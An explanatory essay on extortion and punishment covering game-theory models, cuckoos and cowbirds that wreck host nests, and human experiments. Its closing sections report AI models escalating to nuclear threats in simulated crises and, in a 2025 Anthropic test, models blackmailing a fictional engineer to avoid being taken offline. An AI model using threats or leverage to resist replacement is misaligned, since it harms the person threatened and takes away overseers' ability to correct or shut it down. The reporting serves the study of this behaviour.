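In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Two cooperators therefore get 1 each, and two defectors get nothing. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the defector gets 2. In a single game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

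Cimpeanu and Han (2020), in *Making an Example*, use these payoffs to study publicized threats. In their model, punishers cooperate, and give up some of their own payoff to penalize anyone who defects against them. Some punishers give up more to advertise their punishments. Some defectors respond to the advertising by cooperating with known punishers, but defect against everyone else.

Cimpeanu and Han simulated 100 players who tended to copy whoever was doing better. Without advertising, punishment increased cooperation only if the punished player lost more than three times as much as the punisher. When punishers could advertise while losing little by it, close to half of the players were punishers or cooperators even if punishers lost more than the players they punished. About 70 percent were when the punished player lost one and a half times as much as the punisher. One well-publicized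 punishment could make all the fearful defectors cooperate with that punisher, who then did not have to punish each of them.

Advertising the threat of punishment works only if enough defectors are fearful. Cimpeanu and Han write that it also gives punishers a slight advantage over defectors who ignore it, but their payoffs suggest the opposite. In their example where advertising greatly reduces a punisher's payoff, punishers who advertise and face only defectors who ignore it start to spread once they exceed three fifths of the population, compared with half for punishers who don't advertise.

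These punishers are more like retaliators than extorters, since they want from others only the cooperation that they also give. A population of only these punishers does well. Publicity could also let extorters punish less often, but a population of only extorters would have nobody to exploit.

### Extortion by withholding help

If two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely, one can extort the other without any weapon. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered zero-determinant strategies, in which a player chooses each move based only on the previous round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that such a strategy lets one player enforce a fixed linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. Extortionate versions guarantee that the extorter's gain over the payoff from constant mutual defection is some multiple of the partner's gain.

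For example, with the payoffs above, an extorter could cooperate 80 percent of the time after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 and gets back 1.6 on average, for a gain of 0.6. The extorter receives 2 and gives up 0.8 on average, for a gain of 1.2. In the long run, the extorter's gain is always twice the partner's, and the partner does best by cooperating every time. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) credits Akin with proving that these strategies still control payoffs when opponents base their moves on more than the last round.

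This is a mild kind of extortion. The extorter punishes by withholding help, which saves its own resources, and it cannot leave a partner who refuses to cooperate with less than each would get if both defected. Someone who threatens destruction can demand much more, but uses up resources to carry out the punishment. These models are therefore a poor guide to how much a threat of destruction can extract. They are more useful for studying what happens as extorters become common and start to meet each other.

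Two extorters who meet soon stop cooperating and get nothing, because each cooperates only 80 percent as often as the other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) worked out the effect on a whole population in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. If everyone else cooperates unconditionally, extorters spread at first, but with the payoffs above they stop spreading when they make up a quarter of the population. Tit-for-tat and "win-stay, lose-shift" can then displace both extorters and unconditional cooperators. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, does as well as an extorter against extorters and better among its own kind. Win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round, beats extorters in direct competition unless the population is tiny.

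Hilbe and colleagues also ran simulations in which new players could use any strategy that depends only on the previous round. Only populations of about ten or fewer spent more time near extortion than chance would predict. In a group that small, an extorter benefits noticeably from keeping its partner's score low, because the partner is a large part of the competition.

In larger populations, extorters were never the most common type, but they helped others to cooperate. A lone extorter among defectors does exactly as well as they do, so extorters can increase by chance until defectors are rare. Players using win-stay, lose-shift can then replace the extorters much more easily than they could have replaced the defectors.

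These results depend on which strategies are available. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every setting. They warn that results based on a few arbitrarily chosen opponents may not generalize.

Extorters would do better if they could recognize each other. *The Art of War* reports that Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze found that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable, but effective when players can identify an opponent's type and adjust to it. Suppose the extorters in the example cooperate fully with each other and extort only outsiders. They get 1 from each other and 1.2 from unconditional cooperators, who get 1 from each other but only 0.6 from extorters. The extorters now do better than the cooperators however common they are,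 and can spread until no cooperators are left. But if outsiders could copy the sign that extorters use to recognize each other, extorters would cooperate fully with them too.

### When extorters and victims are separate populations

Extorters also avoid meeting their own kind if they belong to one population and their victims to another. Hilbe and colleagues cite rulers and subjects, buyers and sellers, and animals and the microbes that live inside them. Biologists have also modeled parasitic birds that punish their hosts, which are a different species.

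Even with separation, extortion lasts only if the extorters continue to leave their victims something. Once the victims always cooperate, an extorter in the example could raise its payoff from 1.2 to 2 by never cooperating in return. If extorters do this, the victims lose their reason to cooperate and eventually everyone gets nothing.

Hilbe and colleagues tested this with simulated hosts, each playing against its own group of microbes. When both sides evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved faster, they did better at first because they adjusted quickly to their hosts. Over time, the hosts developed extortion strategies, and the microbes adjusted by cooperating. With the values the researchers chose, the hosts ended up with more than 90 percent of the surplus. Biologists call it the Red King effect when the side that evolves more slowly gets the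 larger share.

Slow change works here like the commitments that Schelling described. The outcome favors the host because only the microbes adapt to the other side. A group whose values or policies are very hard to change might have the same advantage over groups that learn quickly, provided that its victims adopt whichever response leaves them better off. If the victims had a fixed policy of refusal, the group would gain nothing from being slow to change.

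A defender can use the same mathematics. In *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026), the defender in a security game commits to a strategy first, and the attacker then chooses its best response. The defender can choose an extortion strategy, which ties the attacker's gains to the defender's at a ratio that favors the defender. So committing first can help either side, including one that only wants to be left alone.

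### Copying neighbors or working out the best reply

In the models so far, almost any player could meet any other. In *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) placed cooperators, defectors and extorters on grids and networks where each played only with its neighbors. This might have changed how well extortion did, because neighbors who cooperate can support each other.

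It made little difference as long as players copied successful neighbors. If cooperating lowered a player's payoff little enough for cooperators to survive, extorters always died out. If it lowered the payoff too much, the cooperators disappeared first, and most of the players left by then were defectors.

The outcome changed when each player instead chose the strategy that would score highest against its current neighbors, even if none of them was using it. Extorters then survived permanently alongside cooperators and defectors. Without extorters, cooperators died out once they gave up more than about a twelfth of what the other player gained from their cooperation. With moderately greedy extorters present, cooperators survived even when they gave up half of what the other player gained.

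Szolnoki and Perc compare the extorters to a Trojan horse. Extorters can appear among defectors by chance, since they do as well as defectors there, and they sometimes form small clusters. Because extorters give at least something back, a player surrounded by them does better by cooperating, whereas a player surrounded by defectors only loses by cooperating. Defectors then return to exploit the new cooperators, and the cycle continues.

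Whether extortion survives may therefore depend on how agents change their behavior. If they copy whoever has the highest payoff, extorters tend to undermine themselves. If they choose the best response to their current neighbors, a player surrounded by cooperators will sometimes do best by extorting, and one surrounded by extorters will do best by giving in. People and firms probably do some of both.

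### Ruining rivals without demanding anything

An agent can sometimes get ahead by destroying what others have, even if nobody gives it anything to stop. Biologists call it spite when an animal harms another and lowers its own payoff in doing so. Selection can still favor spite if it lowers rivals' average payoff by more, because selection depends on how an animal does compared with others.

Smead and Forber (2019), in *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations*, give the condition for this. An attack costs the attacker c and its victim b. If there are N agents and the victim is one of the N − 1 others at random, the others lose b/(N − 1) each on average. That is more than the attacker loses if

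N < b/c + 1

Suppose each agent has $10,000, and an attacker spends $500 to destroy everything another agent has. The attacker's share of total wealth rises only if there are fewer than 21 agents. With ten agents, the attacker is left with $9,500 out of a total of $89,500, so its share rises from 10 percent to about 10.6 percent. With a hundred agents, its share would fall.

Cheaper destruction raises the limit on population size. If the same attack cost $5, the attacker would gain relative to the others in any population of up to 2,000. If a single attack could do equal damage to everybody else at once, population size would not matter, and the attacker would gain relative to the others whenever it lost less than each of them. Spite also becomes more attractive as the victims become richer. In *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*, Heydon (2023) discusses an earlier finding by Forber and Smead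 that increasing the benefits of helpful behavior can lead selection to favor spite. One simple reason, given the condition above, is that a larger benefit gives an attacker more to destroy.

The biologist William Hamilton thought this hardly mattered in nature, because a population small enough for selection to favor spite would already be in danger, and spite would probably drive it extinct. Smead and Forber tested the objection with simulated populations that could grow, shrink and die out. When the environment could support only small populations, spite did often lead to extinction. When it could support large ones, peaceful behavior won. In environments between these sizes, spiteful populations could last for a long time if attacks did little harm to the attacker. Spite can keep a population small enough for selection to go on favoring it: by the model's birth and death rates, an environment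 that supports about 160 peaceful members supports only about 20 purely spiteful ones.

Spite aimed only at outsiders does much better. Smead and Forber added a type that harms everyone except its own kind, and assumed at first that it could recognize its kind perfectly. When all types were present from the start, this type took over in at least 89 percent of the simulations in their main set. Even when the victim of an attack lost only three times as much as the attacker, it took over in almost 80 percent. When the type could arise only by mutation, it took much longer to spread, dominating 2.4 percent of populations after 10,000 generations and about 62 percent after a million.

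Smead and Forber then replaced perfect recognition with signals that any player could send. This type no longer took over permanently, but it kept returning, and it made up about 40 to 60 percent of the population on average, depending on the cost of an attack. They suggest that some forms of punishment may have begun this way. A group that harms outsiders already has the means and the habit of carrying out threats, so it would only have to offer to stop in return for payment.

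Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, object to calling indiscriminate harm spiteful. Harming a competitor leaves more food or space for the attacker's own offspring, and this benefit is largest in small populations. If the attacker gains more than it loses, the behavior is selfish. They show that spite, which leaves the attacker worse off overall, can evolve only if attackers target animals less closely related to them than the animals that benefit.

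The objection is partly about wording, but it also concerns what the attacker must be able to gain. Patel and colleagues assume that everyone competes for a fixed number of places, so one animal's loss is always a gain for others. This may not be true of agents that each hold their own territory securely. If an attacker has ruined what its victim leaves behind, or cannot occupy it, destruction increases the attacker's share of what remains but gives it no new resources for growth. A larger share would still help if some resources were unclaimed and went to whoever was strongest.

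## Field evidence from birds that punish their hosts

Many cuckoos and most cowbirds are brood parasites, birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the owners, called hosts, to raise the chicks. A host that raises a parasite's chick often loses some of its own. Some hosts, such as American robins, throw the parasite's egg out, but many others keep eggs that look nothing like theirs.

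Biologists have two standard explanations for why hosts keep a parasite's egg. Hosts may not have had time to evolve a defense, or throwing eggs out may do more harm than good because birds sometimes break or discard their own by mistake. In 1979 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed another explanation, now called the mafia hypothesis. He proposed that the parasite comes back to check on its egg and destroys the nest's contents if the egg is gone, so the host keeps the egg to protect its own young. Kuznik (1997), in *Bullies of the Bird World*, quotes Zahavi's wording of the parasite's message to the host: "I am strong, and it is good for you to comply."

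If Zahavi was right, these birds extort something they could not get by conquest. A cowbird gains nothing by driving a warbler off its nest, because cowbirds don't incubate eggs or feed chicks and need the warbler to do both. But a cowbird can easily puncture the warbler's eggs or carry them off.

### Wrecked nests in Spain and Illinois

Manuel Soler, a biologist at the University of Granada, and three colleagues published the first experimental test of the hypothesis in 1995. Soler had not expected it to hold. Over three breeding seasons in southern Spain, they removed great spotted cuckoo eggs from 29 magpie nests and left them in 28 others. Kuznik reports that 16 of the 29 nests were later completely destroyed, compared with 3 of the 28. The experiment could not establish that cuckoos destroyed the nests, because other predators could reach them too.

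Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, studied prothonotary warblers, small songbirds that nest in holes, in the flooded forests of southern Illinois. They put the nest boxes on greased poles, which kept out nearly all the usual predators. In earlier years they had left cowbird eggs alone, and almost every nest on a greased pole succeeded. In 2002 they removed cowbird eggs from 50 nests for a separate study, and only 60 percent of those nests succeeded.

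They then ran an experiment on 182 nests from 2003 to 2006, using each pair of warblers only once. Cowbirds could enter a box through a hole 44 millimeters wide, while a 32-millimeter hole admitted only warblers.

| Cowbird egg | Could cowbirds get in? | Nests | Share wrecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers removed it | Yes | 46 | 56% |
| Researchers removed it | Not after the removal | 16 | 0% |
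| Researchers left it | Yes | 32 | 6% |
| None laid | Yes | 72 | 20% |
| None laid | Never | 16 | 0% |

Shutting cowbirds out ended the damage, so cowbirds very probably caused it. Disturbance by the researchers is also unlikely to have made the warblers ruin their own nests, since the researchers had disturbed the nests in the second row just as much. Warblers started another 17 nests after the cowbirds had stopped laying for the year, and none was attacked even though cowbirds could enter them. Nobody saw the attacks, though. Stephen Rothstein, a brood parasitism specialist who had doubted Zahavi's idea from the start, told Science News for its article *Mafia Cowbirds* that he would like more direct evidence, such as video.

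Where cowbirds had access, nests that had lost their cowbird eggs produced 60 percent fewer young warblers than nests that kept them. Keeping the eggs also hurt the warblers, because cowbird chicks took so much food that some warbler chicks starved, but the loss was smaller. Hoover and Robinson counted the young from only one nest per pair, so a punished pair might have made up some of the difference by nesting again. Renesting seems unlikely to have helped much, though. They followed 20 females that rebuilt after an attack, and cowbirds laid in 17 of the new nests (85 percent), compared with 36 percent of other nests in the same period.

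This high rate also makes the cowbird's threat more credible than Alice's threat to press her button. A cowbird that destroys a clutch often gets a new nest to lay in, so the attack can benefit the cowbird even if the warbler learns nothing.

### Punishment or farming

Some biologists suspect that the parasite attacks a nest only to make the host build a new one, not to punish it for throwing out an egg. They call this behavior farming. A brood parasite has to lay at about the same time as its host, so it can't use a nest with well-developed eggs or chicks. If it destroys that nest, the host may start again, and the parasite can lay on time.

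Farming could still explain part of what happened in Illinois. A bird that farms has no reason to wreck a nest that holds its own egg, so it would spare warblers that kept the egg and attack nests without one. The gap between 56 and 20 percent is therefore a better measure of punishment than the gap between 56 and 6 percent.

Even that gap could be misleading. Cowbirds had laid in every nest from which the researchers removed an egg, so they must have known about those nests, but they may not have found every nest where they did not lay. If they found only 36 percent of the nests where they did not lay and wrecked 56 percent of the ones they found, farming alone would produce the 20 percent figure. Hoover and Robinson think nest boxes are easier for cowbirds to find than most nests, so the true proportion was probably higher than 36 percent. Still, they did not record which cowbird visited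 which nest, so they could not show that the female that lost an egg was the one that came back.

The evidence for farming has improved since then. Zhang, Santema and colleagues (2024), in *Video evidence that cuckoos farm their hosts by ejecting nestlings*, filmed a common cuckoo at a Daurian redstart nest in northeastern China. The cuckoo threw out all seven chicks in less than a minute. Two days later the redstarts were building a new nest about five meters away, and within another six days it contained a cuckoo egg. Zhang and colleagues could not be certain that the same cuckoo laid it, but they had only ever seen one female at a time in that part of the village. A predator raided the new nest before the cuckoo chick could fledge.

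Punishment would make little sense for the common cuckoo, because its chick usually pushes all the host's eggs and chicks out of the nest, so a host that accepts the cuckoo's egg loses its own young anyway. Great spotted cuckoos and cowbirds leave the host a chance to raise some of its own young, so the host can gain by accepting the parasite's egg to avoid punishment.

The large hawk-cuckoos in *Farming Behavior by the Large Hawk‐Cuckoo Toward the Silver‐Eared Mesia* removed chicks without eating them, which is evidence against hunger as the motive. One of the chicks crawled back into its nest and survived. *Clutch Destruction by Common Cuckoos (Cuculus canorus) During the Laying Stage* presents video of cuckoos destroying the eggs of small songbirds called parrotbills. The usual version of farming, in which cuckoos destroy nests that are too advanced for them to use, does not easily explain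 this behavior, because the parrotbills were still laying.

### Tests that found no punishment

Kuznik reports that scientists looked for punishment by great spotted cuckoos in Israel and by common cuckoos in Japan and found none. The Japanese result is unsurprising, because common cuckoo chicks push the host's eggs and chicks out of the nest, which leaves the host little to gain by accepting a cuckoo egg. In Spain, between 2007 and 2009, researchers replaced newly hatched great spotted cuckoos with magpie chicks. *Great spotted cuckoo nestlings have no antipredatory effect* reports no sign that cuckoos attacked these nests, though the experiment tested how cuckoos respond to losing chicks rather than eggs.

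The largest set of contrary evidence comes from dark-eyed juncos, which usually nest on the ground. *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis* (Turner, Hauber and Reichard, 2022) uses records from a research station in Virginia, where researchers had removed cowbird eggs from 116 junco nests and left them in 46. If cowbirds punished removal, the 116 nests should have done worse than the 46, but they did better, and about as well as 1,539 nests in which cowbirds had not laid.

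Only 5 of the 46 nests that kept a cowbird egg produced even one young junco. At that rate, a junco gains little by accepting the egg, so a threat would give it little reason to do so. A 1987 study, however, had found that juncos survived much better alongside cowbirds. The cowbirds also had little experience of hosts rejecting their eggs. They reached the area only in the 1960s, and the juncos accepted their eggs until researchers began removing the eggs in the late 1980s.

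These records are weaker evidence than an experiment because the researchers removed eggs when they had the opportunity, not at random. Nests that failed early gave them less opportunity, which could have made the 46 untouched nests look worse than they were. Rodents also raid many junco nests and could hide an occasional act of punishment. Hoover and Robinson saw no link between cowbird eggs and wrecked nests at their own site until they kept other predators out and began removing cowbird eggs.

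Among song sparrows, fewer eggs produced chicks after researchers removed a cowbird's egg, as the mafia hypothesis predicts. But Turner and colleagues know of only one host, the prothonotary warbler, for which an experiment has documented punishment by cowbirds. They suggest that punishment may be a local habit, or a habit of a few females.

### How punishers could spread

Early critics of Zahavi objected that punishment comes too late to help the egg the host threw out. Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen reply in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* (2014) that punishment can help the parasite's next egg, provided the host learns from the attack and the parasite returns to the same host.

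Their simplest model has two kinds of parasite. Retaliators destroy the nest after a rejection and lay again in the replacement, while the others move on to a new host. Some hosts accept the first egg, and some reject it but give in after an attack. (A third kind always rejects, but it never does better than hosts that give in when attacked, so the model can leave it out.)

Suppose a share a of hosts accept at once. An ordinary parasite then succeeds with a share a of its eggs. A retaliator succeeds with every host eventually, but has to lay twice for those that resist, so it succeeds with 1/(2 − a) of its eggs. Retaliating also takes effort, so assume that a retaliator lays only a fraction r as many eggs as an ordinary parasite. It has more surviving offspring as long as

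a < 1 − √(1 − r)

If retaliators lay 10 percent fewer eggs, for example, they do better until about 68 percent of hosts accept at once. If they lay half as many, that threshold falls to about 29 percent.

Hosts follow a version of the previous section's rule for giving in to extorters. Let n be the host's loss from raising the parasite's chick and s its loss from having to start a new clutch. Accepting the parasite's egg at once is better if the chance that the parasite will retaliate is above n/(n + s). This threshold falls as the punishment becomes more damaging. If starting again is twice as bad as raising the chick, more than a third of parasites must be retaliators, and if it is nine times as bad, more than a tenth.

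The mix of types in the population never settles. When few parasites retaliate, hosts do better by rejecting the first egg. Retaliators then spread because these hosts give in after an attack. Once retaliators are common, hosts do better by accepting at once, and ordinary parasites return because there are almost no rejecting hosts left to punish. Hosts can then start rejecting again. Every type does equally well at one particular mixture, but any small disturbance moves the population away from it. In a finite population, the swings could wipe out one of the types.

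Abou Chakra and colleagues also simulated a larger range of behaviors. Parasites that punished without returning, or returned without punishing, stayed rare. Small demands did best here too. Most parasites evolved to lay a single egg per nest, since a host willing to accept several will also accept one.

The model does not fully explain how punishment starts. Learning to give in benefits hosts only if many parasites already retaliate, and retaliation benefits parasites only if hosts can learn. Abou Chakra and colleagues suggest that other needs, such as defending nests against predators, may have made hosts able to adjust their behavior.

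In the model Hauber presents in *Mafia or Farmer?* (2014), by contrast, hosts never do better by accepting the parasitic egg. A host that loses its clutch always nests again, loses nothing by the delay, and is no more likely than any other host to receive another parasitic egg, so punishment gives it a fresh chance to escape. Destroying nests still benefits parasites unless it always kills them, because ruined hosts build new nests.

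Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2016) object in *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* that a successful retaliator has to return to the same host. The Illinois figures of 85 and 36 percent support this point, at least for warblers.

They also added farmers to their model. These farmers destroy a nest before laying in it, whatever the host has done, so a host cannot protect itself by accepting eggs. Only punishment aimed at hosts that reject eggs makes acceptance worthwhile. The same cycle appears, and farmers replace ordinary parasites in it if they lay at least as many eggs. The cycle disappears if recognizing and removing an egg is harder on the host than raising the chick. Hosts then accept every egg, and retaliators die out. Acceptance in the wild is therefore weak evidence of punishment, and biologists still disagree about whether real hosts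 and parasites go through such cycles.

### From birds to deliberate threats

The habit of wrecking nests and returning spreads if female cowbirds that do it leave more offspring, whether or not they understand what they are doing.

In these models, a host learns that rejection brings punishment only by losing its own eggs, so a parasite has to punish each host separately. A human extorter can rely on a reputation, because people can learn about a threat without suffering it first. But people can also announce that they will refuse. A warbler that always threw out cowbird eggs could not deter a cowbird's first attempt, because it would look like any other warbler until the cowbird had laid.

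Hosts can do little to retaliate, because a cowbird has no nest to destroy and a female weighs more than twice as much as a warbler. Some hosts can defend themselves by denial. Zhang and colleagues cite cases in which wood warblers and European robins attacked a cuckoo so fiercely that it could not throw out all their chicks. But these hosts cannot threaten the cuckoo's home in return, because it has none. States usually have cities and farms of their own to lose, so extortion is probably more dangerous for them than for cowbirds.

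## Experiments with people and AI models

The models so far mostly assume that a target gives in when doing so leaves it better off. But people may refuse a demand because it is unfair, and accept a loss to make the other person lose more. If enough people behave this way, extortion could fail even where a calculating victim would give in. Researchers have tested this mostly on students playing for small sums, and have more recently begun to study how AI models make and respond to threats.

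### Playing against an extorter

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students in Germany each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The students did not know that they faced a program or how long the game would last. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, each player got 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 50 cents and the other got nothing.

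Half of the students faced one of two extortionate programs that used the zero-determinant strategies described earlier, and half faced one of two generous programs. The harsher extortionate program never cooperated after a student defected, and cooperated only about 64 percent of the time with a student who always cooperated. The more forgiving generous program always cooperated after a student cooperated, and sometimes did so even after a student defected. Students could expect to earn the most against all four programs by cooperating in every round. The table shows what two of the programs and their partners would have earned if the students had always cooperated, and what they actually earned.

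| Average cents per round | Program | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher extorter, if students always cooperated | 37 | 19 |
| Harsher extorter, actual result | 19 | 13 |
| More forgiving program, if students always cooperated | 30 | 30 |
| More forgiving program, actual result | 24 | 28 |

Both extorters earned more than their partners, but less than either generous program. Students cooperated in 34 percent of rounds against extorters and in 68 percent against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated, and fewer than 14 percent always did.

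Each ten-percentage-point drop in a student's cooperation lost the harsher extorter 2.9 cents per round and the student 1.1 cents. Hilbe and colleagues regard this reduced cooperation as a form of costly punishment. Slow learning cannot easily explain it, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating. By the same estimate, however, the harsher extorter would have earned as much as the more forgiving program if students had cooperated only about 16 percentage points more often.

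Resisting was also cheap. A student who never cooperated with the harsher extorter gave up about 9 cents per round, or less than €6 over the whole game, and reduced the extorter's earnings by three times as much. Under a threat of destruction, the person who resists loses more than the extorter. If Alice demands $1,000 and presses her button when Bob refuses, Bob ends up $9,000 worse off than if he had paid, and Alice only $1,500 worse off. The students' choices are therefore weak evidence of how many people would refuse Alice.

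### When extortion did better

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Wang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 students, using the harsher extorter and the more forgiving program. They told some students that their opponent was a computer, and let some play 500 rounds instead of 60.

The extortionate program earned more than the generous one only when students knew they were playing against a computer and played 500 rounds. In that case, the extortionate program averaged 2.9 points per round and the generous one 2.3, where constant mutual cooperation earns 3. Students cooperated with the extortionate program in 56 percent of the first 100 rounds and 76 percent of the last 100. When students knew about the computer but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. When students did not know, the generous program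 earned more, and its advantage was larger over 500 rounds than over 60.

So experience alone did not reduce the students' resistance. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to demand fairness from a machine. Another possible reason is that punishing a program is pointless if it will never change. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a person known to follow a fixed strategy would do as well as the computer. If so, an extorter might meet less resistance by convincing its victims that it would never change, as Schelling's account of commitment would suggest.

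Some people also extort others without being told to. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one version of the game let a single player replace partners. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 cooperated clearly less than their partners. These 13 earned 27.1 cents per round on average, compared with 22.1 for the other 16. The partners of the 13 earned only 16.1 cents but cooperated no less than the partners of the other 16, apparently because being replaceable made resistance less attractive.

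Extortion tends to fail where players lack such an advantage. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Cooperation broke down in the other games.

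Punishment may also fail to change an extorter that gains from beating its partner. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extorters earned less from the game than generous players did, but a €10 bonus more than made up for it. Their partners often gave up some of their own earnings by defecting to punish them, but the extorters did not become more cooperative. Competition among agents for shares of a fixed total might reward extorters much as the bonus did.

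Groups may even choose extortionists to bargain for them. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes a game in which several subgroups had to reach a shared target or everyone risked a loss. Voters favored representatives who contributed less and left the others to make up the difference. This game is closer to a threat of destruction than the prisoner's dilemma is, because holding out could ruin both sides.

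### Victims who destroy their own income

In the power-to-take game, a victim can make a taker's claim worthless by destroying their own income. In *Emotional Hazard in a Power-to-Take Experiment*, Bosman and van Winden (2002) first had players earn money by working at a task. One player then claimed a percentage of the other's income, and the other could destroy any part of it before the taker collected. The taker gets the chosen percentage of whatever remains (*Bosman, Hennig‐Schmidt, and van Winden (2016) on Power-to-Take Games*, 2018).

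A player who cared only about money would never destroy anything, as long as the taker left something. But larger claims made people angrier, and anger led them to destroy income. Those who felt most strongly destroyed everything. People's expectations about the taker's claim also affected how likely they were to punish.

The amount a victim gives up by destroying all the money depends on the size of the claim. If a taker claims 80 percent of $100, destroying it all deprives the taker of $80 and the victim of only $20. If the taker claims 10 percent, the victim has to give up $90 to deprive the taker of $10. Takers therefore have reason to keep their claims small, as in the evolutionary models, because a small claim provokes less anger and makes destruction more expensive for the victim.

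A taker can still gain from larger claims if few victims respond by destroying everything. Suppose everyone accepts a claim of 50 percent. A taker who raises it to 80 percent gets more on average if fewer than 37.5 percent of victims destroy everything. So a sizable minority of angry victims might not stop a taker who meets many people from making larger claims, though it would limit how much the taker could demand.

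A player who destroys everything ends up like Bob after he refuses and Alice presses her button, so the game gives some idea of how people might respond to a demand when they know that refusing means losing everything. But the players risked only what they had just earned in a laboratory, and no one else depended on it. Someone who could lose a home or a city might be angrier than these players and still give in.

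### Paying to burn other people's money

Bob could doubt that Alice would press a button that gained her nothing, but many people will harm others at their own expense even if nobody has made a demand. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, let people give up some of their own money to destroy, or "burn", other participants' money, and a majority did. innovations-report's *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners* puts the figure at 62 percent and says the burning was anonymous. Celse (2021), in *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning*, puts it at about two thirds.

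In most cases, raising the price of burning by 10 percent reduced the amount burned by less than 10 percent. If people behave similarly outside the laboratory, their threats to cause pointless harm are more believable than the same threats from somebody who cared only about money.

The same willingness would also make retaliation more common. If 62 percent of targets refused a $1,000 demand and the rest paid, a threatener who spent $500 on each punishment would still gain $70 per demand on average, but it would lose $1,170 if everyone who refused also did $2,000 of damage in return. (The 62 percent is only an illustration here, since burning a stranger's money is not the same as refusing a threat.)

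The experiment does not show what people would do if their victims could identify them and retaliate. In later versions of the game, people also chose differently when researchers described the same decision as creating money rather than destroying it.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

AI models, unlike students, can play out long crises with enormous imaginary stakes. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders publicly announced what they intended to do and privately chose their real action. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

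At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in 95 percent of games, and 76 percent included threats of larger strategic strikes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme option and a random accident built into the game escalated it.

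Nuclear threats and attacks usually led to counter-escalation. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 percent of those that reached tactical use. The few successes came from models that had already shown they would follow through. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even the most minimal. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to its starting position, which happened about 7 percent of the time.

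An extorter would have collected nothing from these opponents, but backing down could have lost them the game. Payne assigned the leaders personalities, including one with a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Losing a simulated city also caused the models no lasting loss. Players could win by gaining territory, so the games did not test threats in a world where conquest never benefits the conqueror.

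Whether a scenario had a deadline seems to have mattered greatly. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every game against other models, even though it had more nuclear weapons than its opponents, which learned that it would hold back. With a deadline, it won 75 percent of its games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. Payne notes that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so he could not fully separate the two effects.

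Credibility did not reliably prevent escalation, and it mattered less than what a player was known to be willing to do. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each with a record of doing what it announced, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished their game by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but their game lasted 40 turns without any nuclear attack.

### Blackmail by AI models

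In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI models would turn to blackmail to avoid being replaced. In a fictional company, a model learned that an engineer was about to take it offline and that the engineer was having an affair. The model had no way to force the engineer to keep it running, but it could threaten to ruin something the engineer valued. According to Fortune (2025), most of the leading models did so in the large majority of runs:

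| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% |

These rates measure how often models made threats, not how often threats worked. The researchers also designed the scenario to encourage blackmail, so the rates do not show how often models would do so in ordinary use.

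*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Anthropic had not accidentally rewarded blackmail. Its safety training at the time consisted mostly of conversations and gave the models little guidance on how to behave when they could act on their own. The models probably fell back on what they had learned from earlier text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

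The researchers then tried different kinds of training and measured the results on three tests that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced the average rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

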